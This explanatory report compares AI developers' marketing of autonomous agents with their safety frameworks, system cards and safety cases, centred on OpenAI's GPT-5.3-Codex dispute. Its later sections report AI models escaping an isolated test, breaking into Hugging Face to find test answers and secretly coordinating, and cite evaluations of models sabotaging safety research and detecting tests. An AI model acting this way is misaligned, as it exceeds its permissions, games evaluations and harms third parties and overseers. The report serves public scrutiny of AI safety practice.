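# How AI Developers' Marketing of Autonomous Agents Compares with Their Safety Documents

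## What do AI developers publish about their agents, and for whom?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal (a text window for typing commands). Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps working on a task, sometimes for hours. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell agents for programming, research and office work. They describe what an agent can do for customers in sales material, and report what they tested, which dangers they found and which safeguards they added in safety documents. Both kinds of writing must address autonomy, meaning how far an agent works without a person directing, approving or correcting its steps.

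Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks an agent to reorder brake pads from the cheapest of three suppliers. The agent opens the suppliers' websites, notices that one quotes prices without tax, works out which offer is really cheapest and fills in the order form. Whether it then places the order depends largely on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and rules on when to ask a person. One harness makes the agent wait for the owner's approval, while another gives the same model more autonomy by letting it buy without asking. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI generally requires employees who use its programming agent Codex to run it with Auto-Review, a check of this kind that picks out risky-looking actions and hands them back to the user.

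### The documents

Developers write all six of the documents below themselves, though some include results from outside testers.

| Document | Main readers | Purpose | Does a law require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch post | Customers, journalists, investors | To announce a model or product and win users | No, but advertising law covers its claims |
| Product page | Buyers choosing a tool or a plan | To sell the product for as long as it is on offer | No, but advertising law covers its claims |
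| System card | Researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers | To report a model's safety tests, their results and the safeguards at release | In part: California and the EU require some reporting on the most capable models |
| Risk report | Outside evaluators, regulators, the developer's board | To judge how much danger remains once safeguards are in place | In part, as for system cards |
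| Safety framework | Staff, regulators, the public | To fix in advance which capabilities trigger which safeguards | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Safety case | Whoever must approve a training run or a release | To argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Not under that name |

A launch claim can come from a launch post, a product page, an advertisement or an executive's public remark. These texts are short, and their authors choose what to leave out. System cards grew out of the model card, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes as a short document that accompanied a trained model and listed its intended use and test data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 is 124 pages long and covers autonomy, cyberattacks, weapons and the model's tendency to cheat on tasks. Google splits the material for Gemini 3 Pro between a brief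 model card and a separate report that contains most of the reasoning, so a customer who finds only the card misses most of it.

A risk report goes further than a list of test results. Anthropic publishes documents under that name, and Meta's report on its model Muse Spark serves a similar purpose. As Samadi recounts, Meta describes the danger before safeguards, then the safeguards, then the danger it thinks remains, so a reader can distinguish what the model can do from what the finished product will do. A finished agent can also be more capable than its model was in testing. In the card for o1, an earlier model, OpenAI warned that its tests set only a lower bound on risk, because better prompts, added software or longer runs could bring out more ability. A customer's harness may provide these.

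Outsiders can check only part of what developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the two 2026 models' strongest benchmark results, because some depended on internal test software and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public interface does not offer. The researchers found similar practices across the industry, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google on some points.

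### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies started publishing them that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to write one, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Since January 1, 2026, California has required companies to publish a framework if they develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed's summary of the law.

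OpenAI now has two frameworks, both concerned with disasters. It wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian law and the EU's AI Act. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) explained that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Ordering the wrong brake pads or deleting a customer's files falls far below that threshold, however often an agent does it.

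The developer first identifies a threat, such as a model that hacks into banks or hospitals. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting both the thresholds and the safeguards beforehand, and being ready to pause if the safeguards are missing. Setting thresholds beforehand matters because a company that has already built a model has a strong reason to set the threshold just above that model's abilities.

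Next the developer tests the model, and how it runs the test can change the result a great deal. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives the example of Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability at the time. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, with one attempt per task, then recalculated with several attempts and got about 0.72.

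Somebody then has to make the determination, which is the decision on whether the results put the model over the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Other developers have comparable bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists several internal councils at Google and, at Anthropic, a process for referring high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

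OpenAI will not release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI ran more tests, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards. By September 11, so many people were using it that OpenAI stopped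 taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as reported by Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI can therefore release a model with even the highest rating if it is satisfied that its safeguards are good enough.

### What counts as a safety case

Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper that helped bring the idea into AI policy, defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the context in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by University of York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), defines it similarly and adds that the argument must be defensible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to training as well as release.

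The most important parts of the definition are the argument and the context. The author has to state a claim and show how each piece of evidence supports it, so that a critic can find where the argument is weak. The case also applies only to a particular context, so a case for an agent that asks before every purchase does not cover the same model in a harness that lets it buy without asking.

Most system cards present evidence and a conclusion about safety but don't adequately argue from one to the other. Samadi observes that developers rarely call these documents safety cases in the formal sense, though readers tend to treat them as such. Stein-Perlman gives the example of OpenAI, which argued in 2025 that its models were not dangerous at hacking because they did not do well enough in professional-level hacking contests. Deep Research, one of its products, scored 70% on them, and OpenAI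 never said what score would have changed its mind.

OpenAI has since moved towards the stricter form. On September 28, 2026, it published its first guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company takes a model from research to use by staff and then to public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

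The requirements for a safety case stand in the September guidelines, which apply to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, each case must cover three things:

- **Alignment training**, meaning the steps taken to keep the model from learning bad behaviour. Staff have to look for flawed exercises that reward cheating, and for signs that the model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour.
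- **Containment**, meaning the barriers around the model. The company must keep attacking its own barriers to find holes, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring**, with a deadline for answering serious alerts. If nobody responds in time, the training run pauses automatically.

A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

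This procedure is demanding as written, and OpenAI says it has not yet achieved it. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The guidelines are also narrow in scope. A safety case for a training run argues that a half-finished model will not do harm inside the company, which provides little evidence about how safe the finished agent will be in a customer's inbox. Reviewers, the board's safety committee and auditors see the safety case, while the public gets a system card at release and, after a serious incident, the findings of the investigation.

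### Who gains from which description

Customers buy agents to save work, and an agent saves more work when it needs less supervision. Developers therefore benefit from advertising longer periods of unsupervised work in their launch posts. Under a safety framework, the same ability may push a model over a threshold, which can set its developer back. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. One reason was Astra, and the other was an unreleased model that had escaped from its test environment, which Heath (2026) also covers in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing as a competitive disadvantage and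 argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

A developer thus has a motive to call an agent highly autonomous when selling it and not quite autonomous enough when classifying it. The executives who rule on the Safety Advisory Group's advice also run the business. This is a reason to compare the two accounts closely, but it doesn't show that anyone has distorted a finding. With Astra, OpenAI made the determination it had a motive to avoid, and announced it.

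Sceptics also suspect the opposite, that frightening safety documents are themselves advertising. Siddiqui's headline about a company that "seizes on rogue AI fears" reflects this suspicion but is hardly evidence of a motive. The effect is easier to see than the motive, since a security firm looking for a tool could read OpenAI's description of Astra's hacking ability as a recommendation. Heavy demand in the days after the announcement is consistent with such an effect, but buyers had many other reasons to want a new top model.

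Safety announcements can also oversell a developer's safety measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside evaluators would get "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Alarm about AI can also be politically useful to developers. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which would bind its competitors too. Lawmakers are more likely to pass such rules if they believe the danger is real, though OpenAI may believe that as well.

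The advertising theory explains some alarming findings better than others. Skill at hacking can make a product look powerful, but a tendency to undermine the people checking it doesn't appeal to buyers, so a developer has much less reason to put it in the headline. Simula's researchers point to a test by the UK institute, reported in Anthropic's own card, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. They say Anthropic placed this result quietly under a reassuring headline, and they found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

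## When do a launch claim and a safety document contradict each other?

Two statements about an agent contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, and developers use "autonomous" to mean at least six things. An agent might run for a long time, finish long tasks, finish tasks dependably, need little help, hold broad permissions, or do a skilled person's job. One of these doesn't imply another. A bookkeeping agent might have access to every account in a firm but still have to ask before each payment. An agent can also run all night without finishing anything if it keeps repeating the same failed command.

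### Six meanings of "autonomous"

Five of the phrases in the table come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model it released in September 2026. The running-time phrase comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes dots, a line of agents powered by Astra, in promotional language.

| Meaning | What to measure | OpenAI's phrase | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
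| Running time | Hours the agent keeps working | "always-on agents built to handle everything" | Whether the agent finishes anything in that time |
| Length of task | Time a skilled person would need for the same work | "many time-consuming life tasks for you, faster than you can" | How long the tasks are |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that end in a correct result | "72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task" | Whether a customer's tasks resemble the test |
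| Interventions | Times a person answers, approves or corrects | "If you don't respond, it proceeds with sensible assumptions where appropriate" | Which decisions wait for an answer |
| Permissions | Accounts, files and actions that the harness allows | "autonomously install and test software" | Which actions need approval by default |
| Replacing a skilled worker | Quality across a whole job, compared with a professional | "handling the most demanding professional work" | Which profession, and how much of the job |

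The 72.6% is a score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI labels it a partial score, which presumably means it includes credit for unfinished tasks, so a customer can't read it as the share of jobs the agent will complete. Longer runs also don't always score higher on the same test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and scored 65.7%, while Astra did better in roughly half the time.

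Developers sometimes measure long runs in units other than hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as "coherently working over millions of tokens in a single task". A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so this is a measure of how much text the model can process coherently. The phrase includes no running time or success rate.

An agent's permissions depend on the customer as well as the developer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace, but users can loosen both limits.

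### How developers word their thresholds

Safety frameworks define autonomy more narrowly. None of the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is based on how well an agent works alone in a customer's office. Until April 2025 the framework had a category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI then split into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown) became Research Categories, which have no such thresholds. OpenAI said its account of how these two abilities could lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough for it to track them.

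Self-improvement here means speeding up AI research. A model reaches High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research ...", compared with what those researchers had in 2024, and OpenAI must then apply stronger security. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either a research agent better than any human scientist or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At that level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

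OpenAI has shortened this wording when applying it. The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes the High threshold as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". The framework's wording is about the effect on a whole company, while the card's is about how one model compares with one engineer. A model could meet one threshold and not the other, for example if it had a large effect on a company but was worse than an engineer at much of the job.

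*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level can't be measured, because OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or "several months". It also argues that a fivefold speed-up is too late a threshold, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it applied, and notes that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up. The complaint about measurement is sound, because vague terms make a threshold hard for a launch post's claims about research ability to contradict.

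Long-range autonomy is closer to what launch posts advertise, but OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a long series of actions "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. Running a shop's orders unaided for a month would not be enough to show that an agent meets this definition. If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the model causes on its own initiative. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about whether that duty also depends on evidence of long-range autonomy.

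One argument that OpenAI allows in such a report is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", the claim that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. A developer that made this argument about a model it sold as an independent worker would have to explain how both claims could be true.

In its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI added three tiers for loss of control, which combine skill with stealth. A Tier 2 model is broadly equal to a human expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, "can operate autonomously for extended, sustained periods of time", and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out its escape from human control. A launch claim about expert work therefore matches only the skill part of a tier. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

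In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document, much of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Astra card, published about two weeks later, still applied the existing definition of Critical cyber ability.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research and development. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely for Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Until March 2025, Anthropic had treated these as alternative ways to meet a single threshold.

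The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. One covers models that have already sped up AI development well beyond its historical pace, and the other covers models that could replace, at a similar cost, any Google team working on improving AI. A separate threshold covers instrumental reasoning, meaning that a model understands its situation well enough, and acts stealthily enough, to get around oversight. A model reaches this threshold if Google cannot rule out that, without extra monitoring, the model would significantly undermine human control. The first version, from 2024, included a level for autonomy itself, based on acquiring resources and running additional copies, but Google dropped it in 2025.

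### Why running time says little about reliability

Suppose an agent completes half of its 16-hour tasks and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/16. A 32-hour task is as long as two 16-hour tasks, so the agent's chance of completing it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

The same formula gives the task length at which the agent reaches any chosen success rate. For 95%, that length is 16 × log(0.95) ÷ log(0.5), or about 1.2 hours.

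| Length of task | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 14 minutes | 99% |
| 1.2 hours | 95% |
| 2.4 hours | 90% |
| 5.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% |

A firm that gave this agent twenty jobs of 1.2 hours each should expect one failure. To complete 99% of 16-hour tasks, the agent would have to be able to complete half of tasks lasting about 1,100 hours, or 46 days of continuous work.

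The agent would still complete about 27% of 30-hour tasks. Its developer would therefore need fewer than four attempts on average to get a 30-hour success to show customers, and could then truthfully announce that the agent had worked for 30 hours. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a browser during a security test. That one success shows that such a run is possible, but not how often another would succeed.

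The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, that all tasks are equally hard for their length, and that the agent can't recover from a fatal mistake. Real agents don't meet these assumptions, and the resulting errors can go in either direction. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found a model remembered its instructions less reliably in long runs. If risk rises during a run, the agent will do better than the table predicts on short tasks and worse on tasks longer than 16 hours.

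Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect on short tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96% of the tasks, so Sol must have kept failing many of the same ones. An agent with such persistent weaknesses will fail some tasks however short they are, so a customer should expect less than 95% success on 1.2-hour tasks.

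An agent can do better than the formula at any length if it checks its work and repairs mistakes, or if its owner corrects it halfway through. The figures are an illustration, and METR's measurements of real agents are better evidence. But no plausible adjustment converts a number of hours into a success rate.

### A test for contradiction

A launch claim and a safety document directly contradict each other if they cover the same model and harness, property, conditions, and date, use the same standard of proof, and cannot both be true.

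A harness can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model does. On OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with Auto-Review. If a launch claim cited one figure and a safety document cited the other, the gap would reflect the different harnesses and would not be a contradiction.

To contradict each other, a launch claim and a safety document must also describe the same property. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI calls the model its most capable agentic coding model to date and also says it does not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. These statements are compatible, since a model can beat all its predecessors and still fall short of a fixed threshold.

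A model's scores on the same skill can differ widely depending on test conditions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI suspects that exposure to older flaws inflated the perfect score.

Developers revise safety documents after release. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, corrected its health results on September 22, and added an appendix on dots on September 29. A fair comparison uses the version that was public when the developer made the launch claim. It also includes checking whether the developer corrected the claim after learning more.

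The standard of proof is the easiest of the five to overlook. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, though it acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. For self-improvement, it concluded that it could rule out High. The cybersecurity rating therefore does not establish that the model has High ability, and a salesperson who cited it as proof would be overstating it.

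A comparison can end in four ways:

- A direct contradiction, if all five things match and one statement must be false.
- A selective omission, if both statements are true but the launch claim leaves out a fact from the safety document that would matter to a buyer.
- Different measures, if the statements concern different properties, harnesses or conditions, and the wording makes this reasonably clear.
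- No safety document to compare, if the developer published nothing that covers the product, including its harness.

The developer of Heron, a hypothetical bookkeeping agent, promises in its launch post that "Heron closes your monthly accounts on its own". But in the system card, published the same day, the developer writes that "Heron does not reliably complete multi-day bookkeeping without human correction". The card describes a test in which Heron completed 22 of 40 sets of company accounts without help.

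Both statements concern the finished product, so the model, harness and date match. The property also matches, because closing the accounts of the firms in the card's test takes a bookkeeper about three days. The conditions differ, because the launch claim rests on a trial at six firms where an accountant answered Heron's questions every evening, while nobody answered questions in the card's test.

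The results of the trial and the test are compatible, and if the launch post had mentioned the accountants, this would be a case of different measures. Instead, the post promised that Heron works "on its own" and left out the help that made the trial succeed, which is at least a selective omission. If the developer confirmed that "on its own" meant without any human help, and that it was promising dependable results on accounts like those in the test, the conditions and the standard of proof would match too, and the 55% success rate would directly contradict the promise.

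### When both statements can be sincere

The statement "we cannot show that it has this ability" is about evidence, and does not deny that the agent has the ability. Staff who have watched an agent finish a three-day programming job may sincerely believe that it can work alone for days. Their colleagues in safety may be asking whether it could sustain a cyberattack while defenders fought back, and may have no test that can answer this.

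Good test results don't always remove such doubt. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of OpenAI's sets of hacking tests, but OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for High ability. The simulated networks, for example, lacked the active defences of a well-protected target. OpenAI also warns in its newer framework that passing an evaluation doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold.

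The defence fails if the developer's own rules require caution when in doubt. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Under that rule, a lack of proof is no reason to withhold safeguards. A developer may have reasons to demand more proof for one ability than for another, but it needs to state them.

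A launch claim and a safety document also contradict each other if the developer uses the same evidence in opposite ways. If a company tells customers that its tests show an agent working unaided for days, it can't leave those tests out when deciding whether the agent is autonomous. It could still argue that the tests aren't relevant to the danger being assessed, since a bookkeeping trial, for example, gives little evidence of whether an agent can hack.

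A developer also cannot rely for long on the absence of a test it could have run. In the browser experiment, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it only for safety and validation. They were not allowed to offer ideas or influence the direction of its research. This kind of experiment is expensive and covers few cases, but it provides direct evidence about long, unsupervised work.

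Finally, if a company has no good evidence that an agent can do something dependably, its marketing staff have no better basis for claiming so in a launch post than its safety staff have in a safety document.

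## Did OpenAI describe GPT-5.3-Codex in two incompatible ways?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming agent Codex, with a launch post and a system card. In the launch post, OpenAI told customers that the model could work on a project for days. In the card, it wrote that it had no evidence yet of long-range autonomy, and it relied on that lack of evidence in going without safeguards that critics believe its Preparedness Framework required. The card is fairly easy to reconcile with the launch post but much harder to reconcile with the framework.

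### What OpenAI told customers

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the model could build "complex games and apps from scratch over the course of days". To demonstrate this, OpenAI asked it for a racing game and a diving game, both of which readers could play, and reported that it "iterated on the games autonomously over millions of tokens".

OpenAI disclosed in the same sentence that the agent had help from a "skill" for developing web games, which is a reusable set of instructions, and from follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug" or "improve the game". These prompts were generic and chosen beforehand, so they can't have included instructions for repairing a particular fault. But they kept the agent working when it might otherwise have stopped, and "fix the bug" also indicated that there was a bug. OpenAI didn't say how many prompts it sent, how many hours each game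 took, or whether other attempts had failed.

OpenAI also wrote that Codex had become an agent that could do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer". It called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used early versions to find faults in its training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. Sam Altman said on X that it was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported on launch day.

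At the same time, OpenAI promoted the model as something to supervise, saying customers could steer it like a colleague while it worked and would get frequent updates on key decisions. The launch post also included a reason for caution, since the model scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, while people score about 72%.

### What OpenAI reported in the system card

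OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. It wrote that it did not yet have evidence that the model was capable of long-range autonomy. It also said that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had to rely on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, which tests how well an agent works through a terminal.

In the launch post, OpenAI advertised the model's record score of 77.3% on version 2.0 of that benchmark, up from 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so even a perfect score would not have required it to change its conclusion. A record on a proxy doesn't prove that a model can sustain a cyberattack, but a benchmark too weak to show long-range autonomy is also a poor basis for ruling it out.

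The card contains better evidence, some of which suggests that the model could work alone for a long time. In OpenAI's cyber range, a model must plan and carry out an attack from beginning to end in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, or 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency".

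The 80%, however, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the model's 16 attempts succeeded, not the share of attempts that succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the model would have about an 81% chance of passing a scenario (1 − 0.9^16). A model could therefore pass most of the scenarios while failing most of its attempts.

Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over much longer periods. It was still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens. This is the card's most direct evidence that very long runs could be productive. But CAISI's experts were using the model to look for software flaws, and OpenAI didn't report how much they guided it. That matters because, under OpenAI's definition, a model has long-range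 autonomy only if it can act without a person directing it.

Irregular, a security company, also tested the model and found more reason for doubt. It allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and switched off the approval requests that can interrupt Codex. When the agent stopped without a solution, often because it had given up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, the testers made it continue. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 53% of attempts at evading defences. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. That failure supports OpenAI's conclusion far better than TerminalBench does.

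Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage AI research when instructed to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. It rarely engaged in covert deception, and the sabotage tasks were short, so the results are not evidence of long-range autonomy. Apollo nevertheless warned that such gains might weaken "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", which is the type of argument OpenAI made about long-range autonomy.

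### Why the finding mattered inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff use its models on the company's own code and computers, often before customers get them. A model good at hacking and able to pursue a long plan could use that access to copy itself outside the company or sabotage research. OpenAI described both dangers in the card but considered them unlikely with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had seen no evidence that the model had the inclination or the long-range autonomy needed.

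In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes this danger in the risk column of the table row on High cyber ability. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past OpenAI's barriers or monitoring might stop the company from controlling all the other risks. In the next column, OpenAI requires safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". They must protect against misalignment and meet the High standard described in an appendix. OpenAI mentions autonomy in the description of the risk but not in the requirement.

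When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months. The monitoring ran after the fact, so it could reveal harmful behaviour but not prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this would not be enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document that must show its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI didn't need such a report if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy. But if it applied to every model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own rules required.

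OpenAI chose the narrower reading. In a note in the card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards were necessary regardless of autonomy. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability and long-range autonomy occurred together, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

### Was the framework ambiguous?

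Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the group's argument that the High rating had triggered the safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. The group also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

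Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. After reading the documents, he concluded that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view. Gallagher also points out that OpenAI said in the card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards for a High rating, and only much later acknowledged that some of its measures might appear to fall short.

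OpenAI rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI also said it was confident that it had complied with California's frontier AI law, which is a separate question from what the framework means. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

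OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, staff work out how a harm could happen and then choose safeguards against it. In the row on High cyber ability, the harm from a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy, so a model without that autonomy wouldn't need safeguards against that harm.

The wording favours the critics. OpenAI limited the requirement to "large-scale internal deployment" and could have added autonomy as a second condition in the same line, but it didn't. The appendix that the requirement refers to fits OpenAI's reading even less well. It includes an argument called "Lack of Autonomous Capability", for which OpenAI suggests evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence. Cybersecurity is the only category in which the framework's main table requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level. If that requirement applied only to models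 with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use the argument to meet it.

OpenAI could therefore have followed the framework, as its critics read it, without building new safeguards. It could have written the report and argued there that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long enough to cause severe harm. Irregular's results would have supported that argument, but OpenAI would also have needed the evaluations it admitted it lacked.

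The missing evaluations are a problem for OpenAI's own reading too. If the safeguards depend on whether a model has long-range autonomy, OpenAI needs a good way to find out, but it had only proxies and expert judgement. It applied safeguards as a precaution when it was uncertain about cyber ability, but not when it was uncertain about autonomy. An ability that OpenAI can't yet measure is a poor condition for deciding whether safeguards are necessary, even though OpenAI could reply that long-range autonomy is a Research Category and has no threshold for a model to reach. OpenAI also had time to work on a test, since it committed in April 2025, almost ten months before the launch, to investing in rigorous evaluations for its Research Categories.

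### What the Hugging Face incident added

In July 2026, OpenAI models did act without human direction for days. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion.

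OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26. Its summary of the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the main activity from July 8, when the agents regained access to the internet, to July 19, when a security alert led staff to investigate. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on the weekend of July 11 and 12. They were supposed to work separately but found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work. Many agents took part, so eleven days is not the running time of any single agent. Some did keep working for days after finding a correct answer, because they wrongly believed that the test required more.

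A research model that OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release was mainly responsible for the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

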